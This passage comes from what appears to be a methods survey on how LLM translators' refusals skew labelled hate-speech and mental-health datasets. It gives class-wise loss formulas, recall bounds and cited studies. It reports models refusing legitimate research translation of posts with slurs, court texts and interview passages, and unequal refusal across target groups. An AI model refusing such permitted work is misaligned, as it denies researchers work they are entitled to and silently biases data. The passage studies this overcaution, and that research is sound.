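Depression data is similarly imbalanced. *Leveraging LLMs for Translating and Classifying Mental Health Data* (Skianis, Doğruöz and Pavlopoulos, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to translate the 3,553 depression posts into Greek. It prints one of the 282 "severe" posts, whose author describes wanting to die, and a "minimum" post about panic and anxiety. A model trained to be careful about suicide is more likely to refuse the "severe" post, but this is a guess, because the paper doesn't report any refusals.

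In datasets labeled for emotion, the class at risk may be anger. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* reports that Llama 2 declined to rate translations of blog posts because of swear words, although most of the bloggers were venting about an event, not attacking anyone. A translation model that refused for the same reason would remove angry posts from an emotion dataset even though few of them were abusive.

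### The count

To count refusals by class, the researcher needs a table with one row for every source post, showing its label and what came back: a translation, a refusal, a block or a blank. The refusal rate of a class is the number of its posts that came back untranslated, for whatever reason, divided by the number of posts it had at the start. The invented dataset gives these results:

| | Hateful | Not hateful | All |
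|---|---|---|---|
| Posts at the start | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Untranslated | 100 | 38 | 138 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 0.4% | 1.38% |
| Share of all untranslated posts | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Posts left | 400 | 9,462 | 9,862 |
| Share of the dataset at the start | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Share of the dataset after deletion | 4.06% | 95.94% | 100% |

The model refused 20% of the hateful posts, and hateful posts made up 72% of all its refusals. These two figures are easy to confuse. If a paper reports only the 72%, readers cannot tell whether the class lost a few posts or most of them.

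The total refusal rate of 1.38% is even less informative, but dividing it by a class's share of the dataset gives the largest fraction of its posts that the class can have lost. If all 138 untranslated posts had been hateful, the hateful class would have lost 27.6% of its posts.

The maximum possible loss for one class can be fairly high even when the total is tiny. In *MultiSlav*, GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of its translations. At that rate, about 20 of the depression posts would be missing. If all 20 were "severe", that class would have lost 7% of its posts.

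Researchers should count refusals after the first attempt to measure the model's behavior, and again after all retries to measure the effect on the finished dataset. They should also read the flagged outputs separately for each class, since the refusal detector may make more mistakes in one class than in another.

*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) used Google Translate to translate English examples for GAHD, a German hate speech dataset. Some slurs stayed in English, and the annotators kept these examples because German speakers use some of the same slurs. A check for leftover English could have flagged them as failed translations. Since slurs are presumably more common in hateful posts, this would have inflated the hateful class's refusal rate.

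A missing answer should also never be recorded as a label. When GPT-3.5 was asked to grade a post and gave no grade, Skianis and colleagues counted the post as "minimum", the mildest and most common class. If the model had refused to grade a severe post, the refusal would have looked like an ordinary wrong answer.

### How the class's share changes

A short formula gives the minority class's share of the dataset after deletion:

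*p*′ = *p*(1 − *r*₁) / (1 − *p* *r*₁ − (1 − *p*) *r*₀)

Here *p* is the minority class's share before translation, *r*₁ is its refusal rate, *r*₀ is the refusal rate of the other posts, and *p*′ is the minority class's share after the researcher deletes the untranslated posts. All four are fractions between 0 and 1.

The numerator is the share of the original dataset that is in the minority class and was translated. The denominator is the share that was translated from all classes, which is the whole dataset (1) minus the minority posts lost (*p* *r*₁) and the other posts lost ((1 − *p*) *r*₀). For the invented dataset, the minority share after translation is 0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.01 − 0.0038), or 0.04 ÷ 0.9862, which is 4.06%.

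If the two refusal rates, *r*₁ and *r*₀, are equal, *p*′ equals *p*, even when the model refuses half the dataset. When the class is small and the model rarely refuses anything else, the denominator is close to 1, and *p*′ is roughly *p*(1 − *r*₁). This is why the hateful class, with a fifth of its posts refused, loses about a fifth of its share.

With more than two classes, a researcher can apply the formula to each class in turn, using the combined refusal rate of all the other classes as *r*₀. For a parallel corpus, each rate is the share of posts missing in at least one language, which can be much higher than the rate for a single language.

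### When the minority class doesn't lose most

Sometimes the sensitive label is the common one. In GAHD, 74.4% of the 3,996 translated examples that annotators validated were hate speech. Google Translate doesn't refuse, but the table shows what would happen if an LLM translator refused 20% of the hateful posts and 0.4% of the others in datasets like these:

| Dataset | Hateful before | Hateful after | Total loss | Hateful share of the loss |
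|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dataset | 5% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 72% |
| HOCON34k | 15.3% | 12.7% | 3.4% | 90% |
| GAHD translations | 74.4% | 70.0% | 15.0% | 99% |

In GAHD, the minority class is "not hateful", and its share would rise from 25.6% to 30.0%, making the dataset slightly more balanced. But the dataset would also lose 15% of its posts, which is much harder to overlook than the 1.4% loss in the invented dataset.

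The rare label can also be harmless. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, an earlier paper on the 452 Korean posts, give the size of each class:

| Class | Posts |
|---|---|
| Potentially harmful | 163 |
| Unrelated to suicide | 97 |
| Harmful but legal | 66 |
| Illegal | 65 |
| Harmless | 59 |

(These add up to 450, two short of the stated total.) The smallest class contains posts that offer support or give neutral information about suicide, which a model has little reason to refuse. But these proportions reflect how the team selected the posts. Few of those it collected with suicide-related keywords were harmful, so it used an LLM to pick likely harmful ones for the experts to grade. Without this filtering, the harmful classes would have been the rare ones.

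Finally, the label may not separate the texts that trigger refusals from those that don't. A dataset of posts about immigration might contain many non-hateful posts that quote a slur in order to condemn it. If the model refused 15% of the non-hateful posts and 20% of the hateful ones, the dataset would lose about 15% of its posts, but the hateful share would fall only from 5% to 4.7% because the losses would be spread fairly evenly across the two classes.

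### Small classes and uncertain rates

Refusal rates for rare classes are often uncertain because they are based on few posts. Suppose a pilot of 900 posts includes 45 hateful ones, and the model refuses to translate nine of them. The refusal rate is 20%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 34%.

This is the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simple "plus or minus" formula in many textbooks. With *k* refusals among *n* posts, its two ends are

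(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

For nine refusals among 45 posts, that comes to (10.92 ± 5.60) ÷ 48.84, or about 11% to 34%. For 100 refusals among 500 posts, the rate is the same but the interval is 17% to 24%. A pilot needs roughly 250 hateful posts to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points either way.

The researcher can put both ends of the interval into the formula for *p*′. If a pilot has nine refusals among 45 hateful posts, and the model refuses 0.4% of the other posts, the hateful share of the full dataset should fall from 5% to between 3.4% and 4.5%.

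Even a small pilot can show that the model refuses hateful posts more often than non-hateful ones, though measuring how much more often takes a much larger sample. If the model also refused three of the 855 non-hateful posts, the interval for that class would be 0.1% to 1.0%, far below the 11% at the bottom of the hateful class's interval.

The interval describes what to expect from other posts of the same kind. If the 45 posts are the entire class and the researcher has finished translating, the loss is known to be exactly nine posts. The formula also assumes that the posts are independent. If five of the nine refused posts come from one thread in which people repeat the same slur, the uncertainty is greater than the interval shows.

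### What dataset papers report

No dataset paper seems to count refused translations by label, which is surprising because anyone with the labels and a list of refusals could do it in minutes. *Translate, then Detect* gives refusal rates by language but not by label, even though every post in its datasets is labeled toxic or non-toxic.

In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) asked five LLMs to classify Urdu social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, once in the original and once in an English translation made by the same model. They told the models to keep the tone and not soften anything when translating. GPT-4o refused to translate 23 of about 4,560 posts (0.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B refused two each, and Qwen2.5 7B refused none.

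Kara-Isitt and colleagues removed all 29 refusals before their analysis and counted them by model, not by label. One of their main measures is how often a model labels a post hateful or offensive in English but normal in Urdu, so a post without an English translation can't count toward it.

In this case the removal hardly matters. GPT-4o missed 2.4% of posts in this way, the lowest rate of the five models. If all 23 posts it refused to translate had also been misses, its rate would have risen to 2.9%, still below Claude's 3.6%. But the effect on a single class could be larger. If all 23 posts had come from a class of 200, that class would have lost 11.5% of its posts.

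Park and colleagues don't give the labels of the two Korean posts that GPT-4 refused to translate. If both belonged to the "illegal" class, that class lost 3% of its posts, about seven times the overall rate of 0.4%. Two refusals are too few to infer much about the model, though.

Skórski's Polish translations are the best evidence against large losses. In a sample of about 200 hate speech posts, 1.5% of the translations had errors, including refusals. The rates were similar for political discussions on Reddit (2.0%) and for tweets about the Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter movements (1.0% and 2.0%). Even if every error in the hate speech sample was a refusal, the interval for the refusal rate would be about 0.5% to 4.3%. Skórski's prompt told Claude to preserve vulgarity and aggression, which may have kept the rate low.

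These results make the hypothetical 20% refusal rate look high for a recent proprietary model. If a model refused 1.5% of the hateful posts and 0.4% of the others, the hateful share would fall only from 5% to 4.95%, which few researchers would need to worry about. A rate of 20% is more realistic for an older model, a strict filter or an unusually graphic collection, such as the Ottoman memoir with 23% of its sentences missing.

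### Evidence from other tasks

Studies of other tasks compare refusals between kinds of text. They can't be used to estimate refusal rates for translation, but they suggest which posts within a class are most likely to be refused.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, the study of rewriting hateful posts, also compared refusals by topic. The researchers divided each topic's share of the refused posts by its share of all posts. A ratio above 1 means that the models refused posts on that topic more often than average. These are the averages for nine models and three English datasets:

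| Topic of the post | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

The ratios for posts about race, sexual orientation, culture and social class were between 1.16 and 1.30. If a model refused 10% of posts on average, a ratio of 1.63 would mean it refused about 16% of posts about nationality.

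The hateful class in the invented dataset has a ratio of 14.5 (72.5% ÷ 5%), but it can't be fairly compared with the researchers' ratios because they discarded neutral posts before the experiment. Their ratios compare toxic posts only with other toxic posts, so they don't show whether models refuse hateful posts more often than harmless ones, which is what matters for class shares. The researchers also counted a reply as a refusal if the model rewrote the post but added moral advice.

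Among toxic posts, models seemed more likely to refuse the more severe ones. For nearly every model, the refused posts scored higher on an automatic toxicity measure than the average post in the same dataset. Swearing seemed to matter less. About half of the refused posts in one dataset contained swear words, compared with 60% in another and only 20% in HateXplain. A fair test would compare these figures with the share of all posts in each dataset that contain swear words.

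Refusal rates were lower than in English for most of the other five languages, but political posts were still the most over-represented among the refusals in French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. A dataset builder with a class for political or religious hate should therefore check that class separately.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, changed only the group that a text was about. They took 800 requests for harmful text from the WildGuardMix dataset and replaced the target in each with a blank. They filled each blank with 41 groups in turn, which made 32,800 prompts. One template is a request for an essay on why members of a group shouldn't have important roles in technology firms. They gave the prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini with and without its safety filter.

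A model should refuse such a request whichever group it is about, but refusal rates differed by group. Among religions, every model refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Among nationalities, requests about Mexicans were always in the three most refused, while requests about Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused.

Khorramrouz and Levy checked the differences with chi-square tests, which compare the observed counts with those expected if every group had the same rate. Every comparison showed a significant difference except gender in GPT-4o. The other models complied least often with requests about transgender people and most often with requests about men and women.

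When a request combined a group with a high refusal rate and a group with a low one, its refusal rate was usually close to that of the highly refused group, rather than a simple sum of the two effects. For instance, models would tend to treat a request about Mexican men like one about Mexicans rather than one about men.

Unequal refusals could have the perverse effect of removing more hate speech against some groups than others from a dataset. Suppose that 60 of the 500 hateful posts target Muslims, and the model refuses half of these but only 70 of the other 440. The refusal rate for the hateful class is still 20%, but the dataset has lost 50% of its anti-Muslim posts and 16% of its other hateful posts. If the dataset records whom each post attacks, the researcher should count refusals by target as well as by label.

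Models can also refuse to process some people's words more often than others'. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, two small Llama models (1 and 8 billion parameters) refused an average of 44% of requests to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. The models often refused passages containing slurs, as well as passages about race and sexual activity, two topics that were central to the original interview study.

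Refusals removed up to 65% of what some of the men said. A dataset built from interviews or long threads should therefore include a count of refusals by speaker, because most of one person's account can be missing even when the average loss looks tolerable.

Still, a run's refusal rate had little relation to how many of the 11 main themes identified by human readers it found. The best runs of both models found all 11, apparently because the same themes also came up in passages that the models accepted. Refusals do more harm when translating a labelled dataset, because each post needs its own translation and a similar post can't replace a missing one.

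## What is lost when refused items are deleted

The simplest way to deal with the 138 untranslated posts in the invented dataset is to delete them. That removes only 1.38% of the posts, but they aren't a random sample. The harm depends on why the model refused to translate them.

### Three kinds of missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why some values are missing. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate them with a survey in which some students don't report their weight, although the school has everyone's age and gender on record. The last column gives an equivalent for a translated dataset.

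| Kind | School survey | Translated dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Some students lose the questionnaire | The connection drops during some requests |
| Missing at random | Older teenagers are less willing to answer, and their age is on record | The model refuses a fifth of the hateful posts, regardless of what they say |
| Missing not at random | Obese students hide their weight out of embarrassment | The model refuses the most explicit posts, and the finished dataset has no record of how explicit a post was |

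"Missing at random" is a confusing name, and Mohan and Pearl cite several authors who call it a misnomer. The gaps are random only among students of the same age, or among posts with the same label, so "missing for recorded reasons" would be clearer. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) explain in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that under Rubin's condition, the pattern of gaps would have been equally likely, given the recorded values, whatever the missing values were.

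Whether refused posts count as missing at random can depend on which data a person has. The researcher who made the translation still has every English post, and can account for anything in the text that made a refusal more likely. Somebody who downloads only the finished Finnish dataset can't do this, and may not even know that posts are missing. For that person, posts refused because of their text are missing not at random.

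Rubin advised statisticians to "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data". For refusals, that means asking whether the model refused some hateful posts more readily than others.

### If refusal depends only on the label

If a model refuses to translate 100 of 500 hateful posts, regardless of their content, the remaining 400 are a random sample of the original 500. Deleting the refused posts reduces the share of hateful posts in the dataset, but those that remain still represent the original 500 fairly.

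The researcher can restore the class shares by weighting each surviving post by 1 divided by the share of its class that survived. The weight is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 for a hateful post and 1 ÷ 0.996 ≈ 1.004 for any other post. The 400 surviving hateful posts then count as 500 and the 9,462 others as 9,500, the same as before translation.

These weights also correct some test scores. On the full dataset, a classifier that finds 60% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 300 hateful posts and 190 others, so 61% of its flags would be correct. After deletion, the same classifier would flag 240 hateful posts and 189 others, so only 56% would be correct. Applying the weights brings the figure back to 61%.

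The correction matters little for some classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, gives each word a score, adds up the scores and a fixed starting value, and converts the total into a probability. According to *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, deletion that depends only on the outcome, here the label, doesn't bias the word scores. Only the starting value changes, so in the invented dataset, a post that should get a 50% probability of being hateful would get about 45%. If deletion depends on both the label and the words, the word scores generally become biased.

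### If refusal also depends on the text

An LLM translator doesn't see the labels, so refusals can depend on the label alone only if the posts within a class are very similar. In the study that had nine models rewrite hateful posts, the refused posts were more toxic than average for nearly every model. The same is probably true of translation, so deleting refused posts would disproportionately remove the most toxic ones.

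Suppose that 150 of the 500 hateful posts contain a slur, and that all 100 refused posts are among those 150. Giving each of the 400 remaining hateful posts a weight of 1.25 would restore the size of the class, but posts with slurs would make up 12.5% of it instead of 30%, because the milder posts receive the same weight.

The researcher can do better by searching the English posts for slurs and weighting posts with and without them separately. The 50 remaining posts with slurs get a weight of 3, and the 350 without get a weight of 1. This works if those 50 posts resemble the 100 that were deleted. If the model translated the mildest slurs and refused the worst, the weighting would only make the mild ones count more.

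Large weights also make results less reliable. If only five of 105 posts with slurs survived, each would represent 21, and a single mislabelled post could noticeably change a score. If none survived, there would be nothing to weight. Mohan and Pearl state the general requirement that every combination of characteristics must have some complete cases, without which the missing values could be anything.

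### What happens to a test score

Recall is the share of a class that a classifier finds. Suppose a Finnish classifier finds 240 of the 400 surviving hateful posts, so the researcher reports a recall of 60%. If it would also have found 95 of the 100 deleted posts, its true recall is 335 out of 500, or 67%, and deletion has made the classifier look worse than it is.

Explicitly abusive posts may well be easier to find than implicitly abusive ones. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, mentions a model that found 51% of explicitly abusive examples but only 10% of implicitly abusive ones. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) found that general abuse classifiers were better at detecting explicit abuse than implicit abuse when applied to a new subject. For example, one tweet called COVID-19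 a biological attack by China, and a classifier labelled it non-abusive.

Deleting refused posts can also make a classifier's reported recall too high. If the classifier was trained on the same translated dataset, its training data did not include the refused posts, and it may not recognise their vocabulary. If it finds 240 of the 400 remaining posts, its reported recall is 60%. But if it would find only 20 of the 100 deleted posts, its true recall is 260 out of 500, or 52%.

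The size of the error is

reported recall − true recall = *r*(*s* − *d*)

where *r* is the refusal rate of the class, *s* is the recall on the surviving posts and *d* is the recall on the deleted ones. Deletion therefore causes no error in recall if the classifier does equally well on both groups, however many posts are missing.

| Deleted posts the classifier would find | True recall | Reported recall of 60% is |
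|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 48% | 12 points too high |
| 20 of 100 | 52% | 8 points too high |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | correct |
| 95 of 100 | 67% | 7 points too low |
| 100 of 100 | 68% | 8 points too low |

Deletion can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose classifier A finds 60% of the 400 surviving posts and 95 of the 100 deleted ones, while classifier B finds 63% and 70. B scores higher on the surviving posts, but A finds more of the full 500, with 335 to B's 322. The WMT 2024 results showed that real rankings can be this sensitive to which texts a test includes.

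### If nothing is known about the deleted posts

The researcher usually doesn't know how many of the 100 deleted posts the classifier would have found, but the number must be between 0 and 100. The true recall must therefore be between 240 ÷ 500 and 340 ÷ 500, or between 48% and 68%. In general, the lower limit is *s*(1 − *r*) and the upper limit is *s*(1 − *r*) + *r*.

The gap between the limits always equals the share of posts that are missing, here 20 percentage points. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the same rule for missing data in general and recommends such limits as a starting point, because they require no assumptions about why the data are missing. To report a single figure of 60% as the recall on the whole class, the researcher has to assume that the deleted posts are no easier or harder to find than the rest, which may be hard to defend.

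The limits are useful when few items are refused, but a common objection is that they are too wide. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case limits for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. The objection can be fair for a parallel corpus. If refusals were independent across six languages, 369 of the 500 hateful posts would be missing, and the same classifier's recall could be between 16% and 90%. At a refusal rate of 1.5%, however, the limits would be 59.1% and 60.6%, which is precise enough for almost any purpose.

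If we make the reasonable assumption that the deleted posts are at least as easy to find as the others, the limits narrow and the true recall is between 60% and 68%. The researcher can partly check this assumption by running an English classifier on the English versions of all 500 posts. If it finds a larger share of the 100 deleted posts than of the other 400, that supports the assumption, though it doesn't prove that a Finnish classifier would do the same.

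Another check is to replace refusals with plausible answers and see whether the conclusion changes. *GYROval* (2026), which measures the cultural values that LLMs express, leaves refusals out of its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to that question. This check is less strict than the worst-case limits, because the models might have given unusual answers to the questions they refused.

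### What happens to training

Deletion leaves a classifier with fewer hateful posts to learn from, and that is the class it most needs to learn. If the researcher sets aside a fifth of the dataset for testing, deletion reduces the number of hateful posts used for training from 400 to about 320. This loss is moderate. Losing most of the explicit vocabulary could matter more, because a classifier can't learn that a Finnish slur signals hate if the slur doesn't appear in the training posts.

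Research on how language models learn from their initial, general training data supports the same conclusion. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The more 4chan text they added, up to a quarter of the data, the better the models recognised toxic text. They also listed the 50 words or word fragments closest to each model's internal representation of toxicity. Of these, about six were toxic for the model trained only on clean text, compared with 11 for the model trained with the most 4chan text.

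*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) similarly found that removing toxic text from the training data made a model worse at identifying toxicity. Both studies involved far more text than a dataset of 10,000 posts. A modern classifier usually starts from a model already trained on a lot of Finnish text, probably including many of the missing slurs, so deletion may have a smaller effect.

Losing some of the explicit posts may also have little effect on a classifier's performance, as long as enough remain. In the 2022 study of implicit abuse, a classifier trained on 1,294 abusive examples did about as well on mostly explicit COVID-19 data as one trained on roughly 9,000 more. But 1,294 is more than twice the size of the hateful class in the invented dataset.

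Testing may not reveal the problem. If the researcher takes the training and test posts from the translated dataset, the explicit posts are missing from both. The classifier could score well and then miss the most abusive posts on a real Finnish forum.

### If the refusals stay in as translations

Some researchers may make the opposite mistake and keep the refusals by accident. The invented dataset then contains 138 apologies, 100 of them labelled "hateful". The odds of that label are 100 to 38 among the apologies and 400 to 9,462 among the real translations. The first odds are about 62 times the second, so an apology would be one of the strongest clues to hate in the dataset.

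In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found an even stronger clue of this kind in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. They had an LLM suggest superficial patterns in the texts, then tested which patterns predicted the labels. In the safety section, the odds ratio for apologetic refusals was 161. That link isn't necessarily an error, because refusing can be the right response to a dangerous request, but an apology in a translated dataset has nothing to do with what the post said.

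A classifier doesn't always use the patterns in its training data that are linked to the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on a collection of sentence pairs by rewriting examples to remove these patterns and checking whether the classifier's predictions changed. When an example contained several patterns, they removed them together, so the effect of any single pattern may be smaller than measured. Of ten patterns, one classifier relied on nine and another on six. Neither used one pattern that had an odds ratio of 10. Still, refusals often open with the same few words, which should make them easy for a classifier to learn.

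The refusals can push a test score to either limit calculated above. A classifier trained on other data would probably treat the 100 apologies as harmless, and its recall would fall from 60% to 48%. A classifier trained on the same faulty dataset could learn to flag every apology, which would raise its recall to 68%, but it might then flag people who apologize on a real forum. Neither score measures how well the classifier handles the 100 original posts.

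### If a missing answer gets a default label

A refusal can also distort results when a model assigns the labels. Skianis and colleagues counted a depression post as "minimum" when the model's answer contained no grade. For suicide posts, the default was "Indicator", the second of five levels, which covers signs of distress. They don't report how many answers this affected or how many of those were refusals.

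In at least one of their tests, the default can't have hidden many serious cases of depression. When GPT-3.5 graded the English posts without seeing any examples, about 370 posts ended up as "minimum", and 98% of those belonged there. So fewer than a dozen posts about more serious depression can have received that grade by default.

The suicide data is more worrying. Only 99 of the 500 posts belong in "Indicator", but the published scores for GPT-3.5 imply that about 350 ended up there in English and more than 450 in Turkish. GPT-3.5 may have chosen that level too often. Or it may have given many answers without a recognisable label, which the default turned into "Indicator". Recording any such answers as "no answer" would have shown which explanation was right.

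### If refusals are left out of a bias test

Researchers who test models for bias face a similar choice. Some discard refusals before scoring the answers, and Kashif and colleagues show what this can hide. They asked three small models how to treat American and North Korean people, and how the models would feel about interactions such as renting a room to one of them. Many of the prompts described the person as having a mental illness.

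All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Questions | American, refused | North Korean, refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 2.15 |
| What should be done | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 1.76 |

A bias test that discards refusals can't detect this difference. Kashif and colleagues therefore put the refusals back and scored everything with seven tools, including word lists, a toxicity classifier and LLM judges. This didn't help, because the tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. With Mistral as the judge and the refusals left out, answers about how the model would feel were 4.96 times as likely to count as biased when they concerned North Koreans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 3.78, which made North Koreans look better treated than before, even though Llama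 refused them more often.

The unequal treatment shows only in a comparison of refusal rates, so even a better judge would miss it if it still read one response at a time. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the scores for the answers. Their evidence comes from a single small model, and sanctions against North Korea, rather than nationality as such, may have triggered Llama's refusals. But reporting refusal rates takes little work, and it suits translated datasets too. Readers can interpret a recall of 60% on the surviving posts much better if they also know that the model refused 20% of the class.

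### When deletion is harmless

Many researchers delete refusals without any of these checks, and sometimes that is reasonable. *CAT-Translate*, for example, acknowledges that deleting every flagged output may have introduced some bias, but considers the collection of medical abstracts large enough that the bias does not matter much. The aim was to train a general translator, which can learn medical Japanese from the many remaining abstracts. Deletion would be harder to defend if the refusals had removed most of the abstracts on one subject, such as sexual violence.

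A rule of thumb in clinical research covers both points. *When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data* accepts deletion when less than about 5% of the data is missing and it is implausible that particular groups, such as the sickest patients, are more likely to be missing. The invented dataset easily meets the 5% limit but fails the second condition, because hateful posts are 50 times as likely to be missing as the rest.

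A low total can hide a very uneven loss in real data too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) counted refusals in 4.3% of its main trials, just under the clinical limit, but the great majority were on two questions about veterinary cases, which it left out of its main comparison. *The proportion of missing data should not be used to guide decisions* states the general point in its title.

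For a labelled dataset, the refusal rate of each class is a more useful test. Deleting refused items changes a class's measured recall by at most that rate, so if the model refuses less than 1% of every class, each recall changes by less than one percentage point. Skórski's Polish translations of hateful posts come close to this standard, with errors of all kinds in 1.5% of a sample. Researchers who also care about subgroups, such as posts against Muslims, have to check the refusal rate of each subgroup, because a small one can disappear with little effect on the rate for its class.

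Random losses are the easiest to accept. Posts lost to a dropped connection should resemble the others, and a second request will usually recover them. For other losses, the researcher can publish a short table comparing the deleted posts with the surviving ones by label, length, target and number of slurs. Keeping the identifiers and English texts of the deleted posts, where the dataset's licence allows it, would let other people test the effect of the deletion.

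## How to translate the refused items another way

A researcher who doesn't want to delete the 138 untranslated posts can repeat the request or tell the model what the translations are for. Either takes almost no effort but usually recovers only some of the posts. A different translator, whether a program or a person, can recover nearly all of them. But if that translator handles only the refused posts, they will differ in style from the rest, and a classifier may learn to recognise that style instead of the hate.

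### Repeating the request

Some refusals happen by chance, so a second attempt can succeed. In the Swiss court benchmark, an identical second run repeated about 64% of the first run's refusals and disclaimers, so one retry would have fixed about 36% of them. Two retries would have fixed about half. The second retry helps less because a larger share of the remaining prompts fail every time.

Retrying seems to work less often when a filter blocked the text. When Tekgürler sent the untranslated sentences of Osman Agha's memoir to Gemini again, it translated 16% of the Ottoman ones and 10% of the German ones. Retries might therefore recover 10 to 50 of the 100 refused hateful posts in the invented dataset.

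At a temperature of zero, a model mostly repeats its first answer, so it makes sense to raise the temperature for retries. The main advantage of retrying is that the same model translates all the posts, so the recovered ones should read like the rest. They still need to be checked for softened language, since a model that almost refused a post may tone it down.

### Stating the real purpose

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* tested whether Llama 3.3 70B refuses less when a system prompt specifies where it is being used. The researchers took 500 of the benchmark's translation and summary requests, half of which had previously led to a refusal or disclaimer. They ran these with no system prompt, with "You are a helpful assistant", and with three prompts that named the Swiss Federal Supreme Court as the setting.

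The shortest of the three system prompts, a single sentence saying that the model was an assistant at the court, halved the refusal rate and also reduced disclaimers. The longest described the court's work, warned that criminal cases can contain disturbing material, and explicitly allowed the model to reproduce it. This prompt mainly reduced disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals. Writing the system prompt in the same language as the request reduced refusals further.

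Surprisingly, the explicit permission did less, perhaps because it mentions explicit and violent material, which may itself make a refusal more likely. This would fit the results of Nishimwe and colleagues, whose Llama model refused more posts when the guidelines required it to keep profanity. But Skórski gave Claude a similar instruction and got very few failures, so the effect probably depends on the model.

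Nishimwe and colleagues found that their guidelines about profanity also sometimes made Gemma 2 add swear words that weren't in the source. If a post is labelled "not hateful", an added insult could make the label wrong.

The Swiss researchers ran each system prompt only once and say that a larger test is needed. Half of their requests had also failed before, and some of those would succeed on a second run with any prompt. A researcher who retries refused posts with the added sentence should also retry them without it, to see how much of the improvement is due to chance.

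For the invented dataset, the sentence could be "You are translating forum posts for a university project on detecting hate speech in Finnish." It has to be true, because inventing an employer or a project would mean tricking the model past its safeguards, and the researcher couldn't honestly publish the prompt. If the sentence works, the researcher should ideally use it to retranslate the whole dataset, because a new prompt can change the wording of translations that were already fine.

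Some institutions alter a model's weights to remove refusals, but in the Swiss test this raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%.

### A model fine-tuned for translation

*Translate, then Detect* compared Llama 3.1 8B with a copy that the researchers fine-tuned on translation examples. Both models translated toxic-language datasets from 17 languages into English, and the same English classifier then scored the translations. The study plots the refusal rates on three scales but doesn't list the numbers, so the limits in this table are approximate.

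| Source language | Refusal rate of the original Llama |
|---|---|
| Thai | up to 20% |
| Hindi, Spanish, French, Portuguese, German, Italian, Turkish, Russian | up to 5% |
| Hebrew, Ukrainian, Arabic, Kannada, Telugu, Malayalam, Tamil, Amharic | up to 0.3% |

Fine-tuning lowered the rate of apparent refusals in every language. In five of the languages, annotators checked a small sample of the posts that the original model had apparently refused. The fine-tuned model had translated all of them.

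The datasets differ in content, so the table doesn't cleanly compare languages. But the posts in Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu all come from one collection, and Llama refused the Hindi ones more often. Hindi also has about four to nine times as much web text as each of the other four. Llama may refuse more in languages it handles better because it recognizes more of the insults. This pattern may not hold for other models. *HaloGuard 1.0*, which used several other LLMs, reports more refusals in languages with few resources.

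The study measured detection with AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic post a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned translator raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly ones with a lot of web text, but tended to lower it in languages with little.

Refusals can't explain much of that loss, because the original Llama rarely refused posts in those languages. Fine-tuning may have made the translations worse, but the low scores are hard to interpret. According to the full results in *Translate, then Detect*, even the best combination of translator and classifier had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49 for Hebrew and the five Indian languages, which is worse than guessing. The Amharic result is clearer, because the best combination reached 0.99 and used the original Llama.

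Researchers don't have to do the fine-tuning themselves, because ready-made models such as Tower exist. Without special instructions, Tower had the best quality scores on three of the four social media datasets that Nishimwe and colleagues tested, and it didn't refuse posts the way Llama 3.1 did. However, it largely ignored their style guidelines, and including them raised its score by at most 0.6 points. Tower therefore suits researchers who want a good general translation and don't need misspellings or hashtags handled in a particular way.

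### A conventional translation system

Paul and colleagues translated English training data into Hindi, including harmful requests that would teach a Hindi model when to refuse. Rather than wait for refusals, they first used a safety classifier to sort the English texts into safe and unsafe. Llama 3.1 405B translated the safe texts, and Google Cloud Translation translated the unsafe ones, which made up about 5% of the data.

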